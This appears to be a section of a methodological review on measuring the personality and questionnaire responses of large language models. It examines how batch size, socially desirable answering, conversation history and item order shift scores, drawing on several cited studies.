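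On this account, larger batches could raise trait scores just by making a model respond more to the content of the items. The version with only positively keyed items is a good test of this, because it has no reverse-keyed items to cancel out the others. If GPT-4's single-item scores had been near the midpoint only because of cancelling, the shift should have largely disappeared in that version. But it was 0.76 points, almost as large as with the standard items, so cancelling can't be the main explanation for GPT-4. It may matter more for weaker models. Five of those that Meyer and colleagues tested, most of them small, gave the same answer to all 300 items.

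### Later models and health questionnaires

No published study appears to have replicated the batch-size experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026, so the numbers from Salecha and colleagues describe an earlier generation. *Plausible but Not Valid* varies the batch size, but for personas answering workplace questionnaires, and even its smallest batches contain a whole subscale. Recent models can still have flattering profiles. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 scored 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, against human means of 3.55 and 3.04, although its extraversion was about average. Showing that the number of items contributes to such a profile would require comparing batch sizes.

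The closest thing to a replication is O'Malley's (2026) *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*. O'Malley tested four OpenAI models released in 2024 on four questionnaires, which covered anxiety (GAD-7), depression (PHQ-9), alcohol use (AUDIT) and lifestyle (FANTASTIC). The models had to answer as a random member of the public. They received either one item per call or a whole questionnaire in one prompt, with 100 trials for each combination.

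The table shows the mean total score when the items were given separately, followed by the mean total score when they were given as a whole questionnaire. High scores are unfavourable except on the lifestyle questionnaire.

| | Anxiety | Depression | Alcohol use | Lifestyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.8 → 7.7 | 17.5 → 5.6 | 2.5 → 5.2 | 61.6 → 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 → 7.6 | 13.5 → 7.3 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 64.4 → 72.6 |
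| o1-mini | 14.1 → 8.5 | 14.6 → 8.7 | 13.1 → 10.3 | 60.9 → 72.8 |
| o1 | 13.3 → 10.1 | 13.5 → 11.2 | 11.7 → 7.2 | 59.6 → 70.8 |
| General population | about 3 | about 3 | 3.8 | 73.9 |

In 14 of the 16 comparisons, the whole questionnaire produced significantly more desirable answers. Both exceptions concern alcohol. GPT-4o's small shift was not significant after correction for the number of tests, and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when it saw all the items. Model size doesn't explain the differences between models. GPT-4o mini, a small model, had the largest shifts on anxiety and depression, while o1 had the smallest shifts on those two and the largest on alcohol.

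O'Malley thinks recognition of the test is the most plausible explanation, but he acknowledges that his design can't confirm it. A longer prompt might instead make the model adopt a more clinical tone, or mixing positive and negative items might move the answers towards the middle of the scale. The scores in the table are evidence against a move towards the middle. On the lifestyle questionnaire, which runs to 100, they started above 50 and moved further from it. On anxiety, where the midpoint is 10.5, all four models ended below it.

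Seeing the whole questionnaire may instead lead models to give more realistic answers, which I find at least as plausible an explanation for these data. In all 14 significant shifts towards desirable answers, the score also moved closer to the population mean. Given only a question about trouble sleeping, a model may answer as someone who has that symptom. When the prompt lists nine symptoms of depression together, its answers may better reflect how few people have most of them. This would also explain why GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when given the whole questionnaire, since its score for separate items was below the population mean. O'Malley warns against reading much into the comparison with these norms, because the prompts gave no age, sex or country. Still, most people are neither severely anxious nor severely depressed, so a more realistic answer on these questionnaires is often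 also a more flattering one.

That explanation doesn't work for GPT-4's personality scores, which desirability still explains better. GPT-4's neuroticism score was close to the human average when it received the items one at a time, and moved away from the average as the batches grew. It also hadn't been asked to answer as a member of the public.

### Measuring the bias with instructions

Comparing batch sizes measures desirability bias only indirectly, because so much else changes with the number of items. Researchers can instead keep the items and their presentation fixed and change only the instructions. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, borrowed this method from research on people who fake personality tests. They instruct the model either to present itself as it really is (the honest instruction) or to make a really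 good impression (the fake-good instruction).

They tested nine models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered as 50 invented people whose Big Five levels the researchers had set in advance. For each trait, the researchers estimated the persona's score under both instructions with item response theory, a family of statistical models that infer a trait level from the pattern of answers. The measure of bias is then

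d = mean of the shifts across personas / standard deviation of the shifts

with the sign reversed for neuroticism, so that a positive value always means a more desirable profile.

This d is the average shift in the personas' scores divided by the standard deviation of those shifts, so it is not on the same scale as the human standard deviations in the batch-size experiment. An average rise of 0.6 gives a d of 2 if the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3, but only 0.5 if their standard deviation is 1.2. A large d can therefore come from shifts that were very uniform, even if they were not especially large.

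With ordinary rating scales, every model shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits. Each prompt contained only one statement, so asking single items does not prevent the bias when the instructions ask for desirable answers. Both instructions also told the model that it was completing a personality questionnaire. GPT-4's answers became more desirable when it received that information. If the same is true of these newer models, their "honest" scores already include some desirability bias, which the difference between the two conditions would not capture. That difference measures how far a model's answers can shift when it is asked for desirable ones, whereas the batch-size experiment measured how far they shifted without such a request.

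Okada and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by making the model choose between equally flattering statements. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each statement was from 1 to 9. In a check on 100 adjectives, the models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. "Treat all people equally" received a 9.00, "Cut others to pieces" a 1.00, and "Don't talk a lot" a nearly neutral 4.98. The researchers then paired "Am the life of the party" (6.47) with "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" (6.45), and the model had to indicate which described it better and by how much.

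The difference between the honest and fake-good conditions shrank considerably for every model, though it did not disappear for some. But the estimated scores usually agreed somewhat less with the personas' assigned trait levels. This may be partly because 60 statements give 60 answers when rated one by one but only 30 when paired.

Another way to measure the bias is to compare a model's answers with those of real people. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) does this with questions from a 2020 American election survey. On average over nine questions, all three models tested chose the socially desirable answer more often than the human respondents did. This comparison needs no second set of instructions, but it uses the human answers as the standard. People give socially desirable answers too, so a model that matched them could have the same bias.

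## Do earlier answers influence later ones?

Earlier items and answers in a model's context can act as examples. Researchers often put a few solved cases at the start of a prompt (few-shot prompting), and the model continues the pattern. Answered questionnaire items have the same form, even though nobody intends them as examples.

The same can happen within a battery. *SCBO* (2026) describes a survey method that takes advantage of this by putting related questions in the same prompt, so that later answers can draw on earlier ones.

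### Copying, style and profile

A model could continue the pattern by copying the letter it gave last time or by keeping up a response style, such as agreeing strongly or avoiding the extremes. It could also infer what sort of person gave the earlier answers and answer the next item as that person would.

Suppose the options run from A (very accurate) to E (very inaccurate), and a model has answered A to both "Am the life of the party" and "Talk to a lot of different people at parties". The next item is "Don't talk a lot", which is reverse-keyed. A model that copies its earlier answers would choose A again, and so would a model that strongly agrees with every item, because A means "very accurate". But a very outgoing person would choose E.

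A researcher could tell copying from agreement by swapping the meanings of A and C for the third item, so that A now stands for "neither accurate nor inaccurate".

| What the model does | Usual letters | Trait score | A and C swapped | Trait score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the letter | A (very accurate) | 3.7 | A (neither) | 4.3 |
| Keeps agreeing strongly | A (very accurate) | 3.7 | C (very accurate) | 3.7 |
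| Answers as an outgoing person | E (very inaccurate) | 5.0 | E (very inaccurate) | 5.0 |

With the usual letters, copying and agreement pull the score back towards the midpoint, while an inferred profile keeps it at the top of the scale. A researcher who knows only that earlier answers have some influence therefore can't predict which way the trait scores will move.

A model might just as well keep choosing moderate answers, or keep avoiding the middle option, as keep agreeing. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found no systematic bias towards agreeing in the models it tested, although different prompts changed their answers a lot.

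No published study appears to have tested letter copying by itself on personality items. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, swapped the answer labels for yes/no questions in one small open model, and several of the conclusions about order effects changed. This is a reason to suspect that letters matter in personality questionnaires too, but the study was a pilot with at most a few dozen pairs of questions.

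### Changing only the earlier answer

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested directly whether one answer affects the next, using pairs of questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?". Armstrong wrote the model's first answer into the conversation, once as Yes and once as No, and compared the model's answers to the second question. The two conversations differ in a single token, so any difference in the second answer must come from the first answer.

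The measure of influence is

κ = log-odds of Yes after a Yes − log-odds of Yes after a No

where the log-odds is the logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. A positive κ means that a Yes makes another Yes more likely. The main prompt asks the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. Nothing in it asks for consistent answers.

Armstrong ran 3,600 pairs on 22 open models. In 21 of them, changing the first answer changed the probability that the second answer was Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the other, the very small Qwen3-0.6B, the average change was 71 points.

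The direction of the effect varied widely between models. In Qwen3-0.6B, κ was positive for every pair. It was positive for only 19% of pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 12% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, so a Yes usually made these two models less likely to answer Yes again. The meaning of the questions could explain this, since someone who calls chess a sport may well deny that it is mainly a hobby. But it can't explain why the share in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 rose from 12% to 81% when the prompt described the model as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, because the questions meant the same under both prompts.

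Armstrong also traced the effect inside the models. Answering Yes leaves a model in a different internal state from answering No, and a large part of that difference is the same whatever the topic. When Armstrong removed this shared part from the computation, at most 17% of the influence remained in any model. Because the shared part is the same for chess and for politicians, it looks more like a record of having agreed than a profile of the respondent, though its effect on the next answer depends on the question.

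These are yes/no questions with inserted answers, so the numbers don't apply to personality items. The models are also fairly small. However, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) found in *Old Habits Die Hard* that one refusal or one false statement in a conversation tends to make another more likely, and that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 largely follow the same pattern as open models.

### A questionnaire with and without its history

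The main evidence on personality items comes from CAPE, a framework by Sandhan and colleagues. They gave seven models 120 Big Five items, either each in a fresh context or all in one conversation that kept the earlier items and answers. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and the newest were from 2024.

Each condition had three runs, which were identical in the baseline condition. In the other conditions, the runs differed in temperature, the wording or order of the answer options, the instructions, or the wording of the items. This tested whether a model gives the same answers despite such changes.

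The study's simplest measure is the total agreement rate, the percentage of items that received the same score in all three runs. If a model picked from the five options at random, the rate would be about 4%.

Trajectory consistency instead compares the shapes of the lines formed by each run's scores, taken in order. Sandhan and colleagues smooth each line over four neighbouring items, rescale all three lines to the same mean and spread, and fit a curve with an uncertainty band to each. At every point, they divide the width shared by all three bands by the total width they cover, then average these ratios over the questionnaire. The result is 100% if the bands coincide. Because of the rescaling, two runs can match perfectly even if every score in one is a point higher than in the other.

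The table gives the total agreement rate without history, followed by the rate with history.

| | Reordered options | Reworded instructions | Paraphrased items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.7 → 59.2% | 25.8 → 20.8% | 71.7 → 60.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 45.0 → 90.8% | 52.5 → 32.5% | 54.2 → 85.0% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 36.7 → 40.8% | 45.8 → 65.8% | 57.5 → 65.0% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 24.2 → 43.3% | 25.8 → 32.5% | 28.3 → 65.0% |
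| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3 → 25.8% | 39.2 → 16.7% | 55.0 → 50.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.5 → 35.8% | 13.3 → 76.7% | 46.7 → 73.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 54.2 → 66.7% | 43.3 → 43.3% | 54.2 → 63.3% |

Across all five kinds of change, letting models see their earlier answers raised agreement between runs in 26 of 35 comparisons and lowered it in eight. With reordered options, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer in all three runs to 54 of the 120 items when it saw them separately, and to 109 when it could see its earlier answers. But when the instructions changed, seeing its earlier answers reduced the number from 63 to 39. Sandhan and colleagues attribute this to the model's heavy training to follow instructions, which may make it react to small differences in wording.

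Carryover could explain both results. If a model always repeated its first answer, three runs that began with B would agree on all 120 items, but if one of them began with D, the three would agree on none. Carryover makes runs more alike when they start alike, and it can make them less alike when the first few answers differ. New instructions are a likely cause of such an early difference.

The two measures don't always change together. For GPT-4-Turbo with reworded instructions, trajectory consistency rose from 24% to 33% while agreement fell. The runs had more similar shapes even though fewer answers were identical, which could happen if each run settled at its own level. With paraphrased items, Claude-3.5-Haiku's agreement more than doubled, but its profile did not become more stable. Its trajectory consistency stayed at about 19%, and a related measure that compares the five trait scores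 fell from 83% to 66%.

In a separate experiment, Sandhan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its agreement fell from 64% without history to 14% with it. They report that the model sometimes looked for a pattern the user might expect, sometimes tried to match its earlier answers, and sometimes went with the majority of them. Using different strategies in different runs would produce this kind of disagreement. Tosato and colleagues also found that including the history can make answers more variable. Reasoning models have become much more common since, so the gains in the table may not be a good guide to current models.

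### Adding the history gradually

To find out why conversation history raises agreement, Sandhan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo only its most recent question–answer pairs. As they increased the number of pairs, the scores came closer to those from the full conversation. They conclude that the pairs serve as few-shot examples.

The experiment supports this less than it seems to. Once the model keeps all its earlier pairs, its context is identical to the full conversation, so the scores have to converge, apart from random variation. Knowing how few pairs are enough for convergence would be more informative. Copying, style and an inferred profile would also all have more effect as the history grows, so we can't tell from convergence which of them is responsible.

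History also changed the answers. Sandhan and colleagues compared each item's score in the two settings, where a 4-point difference means moving from one end of the scale to the other. Of the four models in this analysis, Gemini-1.5-Flash changed least, followed by Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The two GPT models also had the largest shifts in their trait profiles, so their answers described a different personality even though they had become more repeatable in most conditions.

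### Replacing every earlier answer with the middle option

The models chose option C, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", only two or three times in 120 items. Sandhan and colleagues used this rarity to test how much earlier answers control the next one. They replaced every earlier answer in the conversation with C, as if the model had chosen it.

GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo then chose C about 30 to 35 times. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B moved to it entirely.

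A simple model of repetition, which Kang uses for yes/no questions, helps to put a number on the influence. Suppose a share c of the answers repeat the earlier answer, and the rest are what the model would have given anyway. If p₀ is the usual frequency of option C, its new frequency is

p = c + (1 − c) × p₀

For the GPT models, p₀ is about 0.02 and p is between 0.25 and 0.29, so c is roughly a quarter. For the other two, c is 1. The formula treats all items alike, which is probably wrong, because a model is more likely to change its answer on an item where its preference was weak.

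The remaining answers show that something besides the history matters, but calling it a personality goes too far. Sandhan and colleagues interpret these answers as a sign that the GPT models keep relying on their intrinsic personality, while the other two models answer purely from the history.

The published comparison counts how often each letter occurred before and after the replacement, but doesn't show whether each item kept the same answer. A model could choose C 30 times and change its answers to many of the other 90 items without changing the counts much. The models' response style of avoiding the middle option could also account for part of the remainder. So could social desirability bias, since a model that rejects every statement about insulting people would keep doing so whatever the history contains.

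Even if a model did give the same answers to the same items, this would only show that it has a stable default on the questionnaire. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* found that the profiles models produce on established questionnaires do not match those derived from the probabilities they assign to text. Whether to call a default a personality depends on whether it predicts the model's other behavior.

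The conclusion about Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B also has a weakness. A long row of identical answers is a far stronger pattern than any normal history. These two models changed less than the GPT models when the history contained their own answers, which vary from item to item. They may follow a uniform pattern completely and still be influenced little by an ordinary history.

Neutral answers are also a poor choice for finding out what a model takes from its history, because the model would choose C whether it was copying earlier answers, keeping to a neutral style, or answering as a person who is neutral on everything. These three explanations would have predicted different results if the false answers had described a shy and anxious person, using both positively keyed and reverse-keyed items.

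### Can a model infer a profile from answers?

Inferring a profile is the most demanding of the three, but there is good evidence that larger models can do it. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to seven questionnaires. The questionnaires had 114 items and 16 subscales in total and covered empathy, mood, loneliness, the Big Five and other subjects.

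The researchers put one student's answers to one questionnaire in the prompt and asked the model to answer the other six as that student. Each new item went into a separate call, so the prompt contained the student's answers but never the model's own. They repeated this with every questionnaire as the source. They correlated the students' real scores on the source questionnaire with the scores the model predicted on the others, and compared these correlations with those between the students' real scores.

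The 14 models tested were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and half had further training to follow instructions. Larger models came closer to the pattern of correlations found among the students. For Qwen 14B Instruct, the largest instruction-trained model, the predicted correlations correlated with the real ones at 0.81.

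Larger models also exaggerated the correlations between subscales. When the predicted correlations were regressed on the real ones, the slope was 0.52 for the smallest Qwen Instruct model and 1.53 for the largest. With a slope of 1.5, two subscales that correlate at 0.30 among students correlate at roughly 0.45 in the model's predictions.

Some of this exaggeration could arise because students' careless answers weaken the real correlations. When Hsu and colleagues corrected for this and treated each questionnaire as one scale, the slopes for models with at least 7 billion parameters were still 1.19 to 1.39. But with all 16 subscales, the corrected slopes were 0.62 to 0.92, so the exaggeration disappeared. They trust the first set more because several subscales have only two items, which makes the correction unreliable.

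Copying can't easily produce these results. In this study, each Big Five trait has two items, one of which is reverse-keyed. A model that repeated the same number or always agreed would score at the midpoint on all five traits for every student, and scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. The argument is weaker for the questionnaires on mood and life satisfaction, which have no reverse-keyed items. A model could produce a correlation on those by carrying over a student's habit of choosing high numbers.

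Hsu and colleagues also looked for the profile inside the models. They derived a direction for each subscale by comparing the model's internal state when the prompt showed very high answers with its state when the prompt showed very low ones. In Qwen 14B Instruct, subscales that correlate among students also tended to have similar directions (a correlation of 0.66). In the base models, the correlation was never above 0.14. Yet Qwen 14B Base had a behavioural slope of 1.28, so a model can make the predictions without this structure, or at least without a version this method detects. The researchers state that their results don't show that the models use these directions to answer.

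*From Five Dimensions to Many* shows more of the process because some of its models write out their reasoning. Given a person's 20 Big Five answers, these models wrote a short summary of the personality, then used it to answer the new items. Predictions made from the summary alone matched the human correlations about as well as predictions made from the original answers. Gemini 2.5 also exaggerated the correlations equally, with a slope of 1.42, whether it answered the new items one at a time or together. This suggests that when a prompt already describes a person well, the model's earlier answers to new items may have little effect on its later ones.

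These results show that models can infer a profile, but not that they do so unasked. Hsu and colleagues told the model to answer as the student would, "maintaining consistency with this psychological profile". Instructions make a big difference. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), models received some of a person's survey answers and had to infer the others. When told to contradict the earlier answers instead, the models matched the person's real answers less often than chance would produce. To avoid the real answers that reliably, a model must first work out which answer fits.

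These experiments are close to the actual task in studies with personas. When a model gives its default answers, it hasn't been told to fit them to a profile. CAPE shows that earlier answers still influence later ones in that case, but it doesn't show that the model infers a personality from them.

### Agreement across runs and agreement between items

A model that answers "very accurate" to every item has a total agreement rate of 100%, even though it claims both to trust people and to distrust them. A model can have agreement across runs without logical agreement, or the reverse, because the first measures whether it repeats its answers and the second requires its answers to different items to be compatible.

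Sandhan and colleagues tested whether models' answers to paired items were logically consistent. In 38 pairs, the items meant nearly the same thing, such as taking charge and trying to lead others. In 73 pairs, they were opposites, such as distrusting people and trusting what people say. The models did well on the similar pairs and poorly on the opposites.

Copying and a habit of agreeing would both produce this result, because giving the same answer twice is right for similar items and wrong for opposite ones. An inferred profile should help with both kinds, so the poor performance on opposites is evidence against profile inference as the main influence on these models' default answers. But it isn't evidence that the history caused the problem, because Meyer and colleagues found a strong response bias even when each item was given in a fresh context.

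The scoring is also in doubt. Sandhan and colleagues count an opposite pair as correct if the two scores fall on different sides of 2.5. This works for the original answers, but elsewhere in the paper "score" means the value after rescoring. A model that consistently trusts people would then get a high score on both items in a pair about trust. If the test used rescored values, it would have marked consistent answers as errors.

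## Does the order of the items change the result?

In single-item presentation, the order of the items can't change the answers because each call contains only one item, so order effects can occur only in joint administration. In sequential presentation, the order determines which items and answers are in the context when the model reaches a given item. A battery contains every item, but the order still determines which answers the model has already written by the time it reaches each one.

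Two runs can also differ by chance, even at temperature 0, where a model should always return its most probable answer. When Sandhan and colleagues repeated the same single-item prompts three times at this setting, Gemini-1.5-Flash, Claude-3.5-Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answers every time, but GPT-4-Turbo did so for only 84% of the items. OpenAI acknowledges that its chat models are not fully deterministic. To measure the effect of item order in such a model, researchers have to compare the differences between orders with the differences between repeats of the same order.

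### Shuffling a questionnaire 250 times

The most extensive order experiment is part of PERSIST, a test framework that Tosato and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They used the 44 BFI items and the 27 items of the Short Dark Triad, which measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The models received the items one by one, with the conversation history included, in 250 random orders at temperature 0. The opening prompt told the models that they were taking part in a psychological evaluation, so it is less likely that results differed between orders because some orders revealed this sooner.

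The abstract gives 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. The methods section lists 29 models, including two Claude models that are not open, and limits six of the 29 to the reasoning experiments. The remaining 23 have 1 to 405 billion parameters, and the comparison with and without history also includes 23 models. The counts below follow the methods section, although the plots of the order results also include DeepSeek V3, one of the six.

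For each item, Tosato and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the answers across the 250 orders. Even models with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. An item reaches 0.3 if the model's answer differs from its usual one by one point in 10% of the orders, or by two points in about 2% of them. This spread is modest for a single item, but it comes entirely from reordering the items, which should make no difference.

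Larger models' answers varied less (p < 0.001 for the correlation between size and standard deviation). Tosato and colleagues warn that this may partly be a ceiling effect, because the larger models also gave more extreme answers. The standard deviation of an item's answers can be as high as 2 if they average 3, with half at 1 and half at 5, but it can't exceed 0.87 if they average 4.8.

Temperature 0 also affects what the standard deviation measures. Suppose a model gives answer 3 a probability of 0.51 and answer 4 a probability of 0.49. If a different preceding item moves 0.02 of probability from 3 to 4, the model's answer changes by a whole point. When the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10, the same shift doesn't change the answer. Tosato and colleagues recorded perplexity, which here is the inverse of the probability of the chosen answer. It correlated with the standard deviation at 0.47,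 so answers tended to vary more where the models were less certain, but uncertainty doesn't account for all of the variation.

Items that don't suit language models are not the main cause of the variation either. The researchers rewrote the questionnaires for language models, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", and the answers varied about as much as before.

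Order also matters when a model answers as a persona. The answers varied less across orders when the models played a Buddhist monk or a teacher than when they played the usual assistant. They varied more when the models had a schizophrenia profile. An antisocial profile did not significantly change the variation.

Models that reasoned before answering varied more than models that answered directly. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers ran the comparison at temperature 0.6. A model that writes out its reasoning samples many tokens at random before it reaches an answer, so some of the extra variation might have appeared even if the order had stayed the same.

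### Grouped and rotating orders

Random orders show how much the answers vary, but not which arrangements change them most. In CAPE, Sandhan and colleagues compared a random order with one that grouped the items by trait and one that rotated through the five traits, one item at a time. They tested four models, all with conversation history.

GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo had similar trait profiles in every item order. The profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, especially when the items were grouped by trait. Sandhan and colleagues consider the GPT models more human-like in this respect, citing Schell and Oswald (2013), who found that item order matters little for people. They chart the profiles but give no measure of the differences, so "considerably" is their judgement.

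Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B were also the two models that switched entirely to option C when the researchers changed all of the models' earlier answers to C. A strong dependence on earlier answers would explain both results. In a grouped questionnaire, many related items immediately follow the first few answers about a trait, so those answers can influence the trait score more.

These two models also gave identical answers to all 120 items when Sandhan and colleagues repeated the questionnaire in the same order with the history included. The GPT models gave the same answers to only about 92% of the items. A model can therefore repeat its answers exactly in one order and still produce a different profile in another.

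Researchers can check a questionnaire for order effects by collecting the answers again with the items in random order. Kim and Cho (2026) did this in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered survey questions about media and AI use as thousands of invented Koreans, with the whole questionnaire in one prompt. In both the original fixed order and the random order, the model underestimated how many people watch short-form videos, so the fixed order was not the only cause of that error.

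This doesn't rule out an order effect, since an error can persist and still change in size.

### Stable trait scores can hide unstable items

The GPT models' profiles were stable, but their answers to individual items may not have been. In the scoring example with four Extraversion items, the rescored values were 4, 5, 4 and 3, which gave a trait score of 4.0. If presenting the items in another order had changed those values to 5, 4, 3 and 4, every answer would have changed by a point, but the trait score would still be 4.0.

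How much of the variation in the items reaches the trait score depends on whether they move together. Let s be the standard deviation of each item across orders, k the number of items, and r the average correlation between their movements after rescoring. The standard deviation of the trait score is

s × √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

The BFI has eight Extraversion items. With s = 0.3, the formula gives the following values:

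| Correlation between the items' movements | Standard deviation of the trait score |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 1 (all move together) | 0.30 |

Order effects of the same size on single items can be harmless or serious for a trait score, depending on whether they shift the items in the same direction. Most of the effect cancels out if each order raises some item scores and lowers others, but not if an early answer makes the model respond as a more outgoing person throughout.

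The same caution applies to the batch-size experiment, in which Salecha and colleagues found about the same average desirability bias whether or not they shuffled the items. If each of their 100 items varied independently across orders, with a standard deviation of 0.5 (well above the 0.3 in PERSIST), the mean of all the items would have a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging over their 30 trials would reduce that to less than 0.01, too little to notice next to a shift of 0.8 points.

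Their result makes it unlikely that one particular order caused the bias. But it gives little information about how stable individual answers are, which researchers need to know if they analyse single items or the correlations between them.

### Does conversation history make answers more or less stable?

Models usually gave more consistent answers in CAPE when they could see the conversation history, but in PERSIST the history often made their answers less consistent. Tosato and Hegazy (2024) had unexpectedly found the same drop in consistency in *LLMs and Personalities*, a workshop paper that preceded PERSIST.

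Tosato and colleagues couldn't use shuffled items for this comparison, because order has no effect without history. Instead, they used paraphrases of the items, written by a language model and checked by two of the researchers. They then compared how much the answers varied with and without history.

| Model size | Number of models | Effect of history on the spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 billion parameters | 19 | Increased (p < 0.001) |
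| 50 billion parameters or more | 4 | Decreased (p < 0.001) |

For the large models, Tosato and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.125 with only four observations. Their p-value is lower than that, so they must have treated individual items as observations. The result is therefore strong evidence about these four models, but much weaker evidence about large models in general.

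A plausible explanation for the disagreement between the studies is that CAPE repeated the items in the same order, while PERSIST changed the history from run to run. Let r be the answer to an item, and H the earlier items and answers in the context. The variance of r across runs has two parts:

Var(r) = E[Var(r | H)] + Var(E[r | H])

The first part is the variation that remains when the history is the same. The second is the variation between the average answers that different histories produce. Carryover can reduce the first part, because earlier answers settle an item on which the model would otherwise waver. It also creates the second part whenever the history changes. Here is an invented example for one item:

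| | Variance with the same history | Variance between histories | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| History, same order in every run | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |
| History, new order in every run | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

Earlier answers influence later ones equally strongly in the last two rows. But a researcher who repeats one order would conclude that they make the model more stable, while one who shuffles the items would conclude that they make it less stable.

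Neither study tested this explanation, but much of it fits their methods. Sandhan and colleagues state that the three runs in each condition used the same question order, so the histories were similar. They were not identical, because the researchers changed the instructions or the answer options between runs. The PERSIST order experiment used a temperature of 0, which leaves almost no variation for a given history, so nearly all of the spread must come from differences between histories. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B show the same pattern within a single study, with identical answers in one order and changed profiles in another.

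This explanation works less well for the PERSIST history comparison, where the wording changed but the order did not. CAPE also has a condition with paraphrased items, in which the text of the history differed between runs. History still raised agreement in five of the seven models, so changing the history does not on its own make answers less consistent.

Model size explains this part better. With paraphrased items, including the history lowered agreement for Llama-3.1-8B, the only model in CAPE with a published size below 50 billion parameters. It raised agreement for the two larger Llama models, which have 70 and 405 billion parameters. Both studies therefore found more consistency in large models, and the small model in CAPE changed in the direction expected from PERSIST's results.

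The evidence from that small model is weak, though. Its agreement fell from 55.0% to 50.8%, a difference of five items out of 120, and the average distance between the runs' scores decreased slightly, from 0.54 to 0.52. Agreement fell more clearly, from 40% to 24%, when the runs differed in temperature. The wording and order were constant in that condition, but random differences in the early answers could still have made the runs diverge.

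### Testing what kind of carryover causes an order effect

An order effect shows that the earlier text affects the answer, but not how the model uses that text. Kang tried a more specific test, the QQ equality. QQ stands for "quantum question". The equality comes from a theory of human judgement that borrows its mathematics from quantum physics, but testing it requires only ordinary probabilities.

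Take two yes/no questions, A and B. One group answers A first, and another answers B first. The equality holds if the share of people who give different answers to the two questions is the same in both groups. Kang writes the difference as

q = P(the answers differ | A first) − P(the answers differ | B first)

so the equality holds when q = 0.

In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents rated Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when the question about him came first, and 57% did when it followed the same question about Al Gore. Gore's rating was 68% when his question came first and 60% when it came second. Despite these shifts, the probability of giving the two men different ratings was 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other, so the difference, q, was about 0.004 in magnitude. According to Kang, earlier researchers found that this probability was approximately equal in both orders in 72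 datasets, most of them from national surveys.

Kang proves that simple repetition also satisfies the equality. Suppose 40% of people answer Yes to "Am the life of the party" when it is asked first, and 80% answer Yes to "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" when that is asked first. Suppose also that a quarter of the second answers repeat the first one, and the rest are what people would have answered anyway.

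| | "Life of the party" first | "Talk to a lot of people" first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 34% | 44% |
| Yes only to "life of the party" | 6% | 6% |
| Yes only to "talk to a lot of people" | 36% | 36% |
| No to both | 24% | 14% |
| Different answers | 42% | 42% |

Each item's share of Yes answers changes by 10 percentage points with the order, but q is 0. If people instead repeat a quarter of their Yes answers but never a No, the answers differ in 54% of cases in the first order and 44% in the second, so q is 0.10. For personality items, the test could therefore help distinguish general repetition from a tendency to keep agreeing.

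Kang's pilot used 18 pairs of questions, mostly from opinion surveys, and one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Kang wrote each possible first answer into the conversation and recorded the probability of each second answer. The equality failed for 13 of the 18 pairs, if values of q between −0.02 and 0.02 count as zero.

These verdicts are weak evidence about the kind of carryover, because the model was almost certain of most answers. In 17 of the 18 pairs, more than half of the measured probabilities were above 0.99 or below 0.01. When Kang told the model to answer as a survey respondent, this was also true of seven of the eight pairs tested.

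If every probability is 0 or 1, the two answers either always differ or never do, so q can only be −1, 0 or 1, and a difference such as the 0.10 above can't appear. The equality can also hold trivially. In one pair, the model always answered No to both questions when B came first. When A came first, it answered Yes to both with probability 0.39 and No to both otherwise. The answers never differed in either order, so q was 0, even though the order changed the probability of a Yes to each question by 39 percentage points.

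The 0.39 is an average over two label assignments. Kang labeled the answers A and B, then ran each survey pair again with the labels swapped. Based on the published order effects, the probability of answering Yes to both questions was about 0.68 with one assignment and 0.09 with the other. For four of the 13 pairs tested this way, swapping the labels changed whether the equality was judged to hold.

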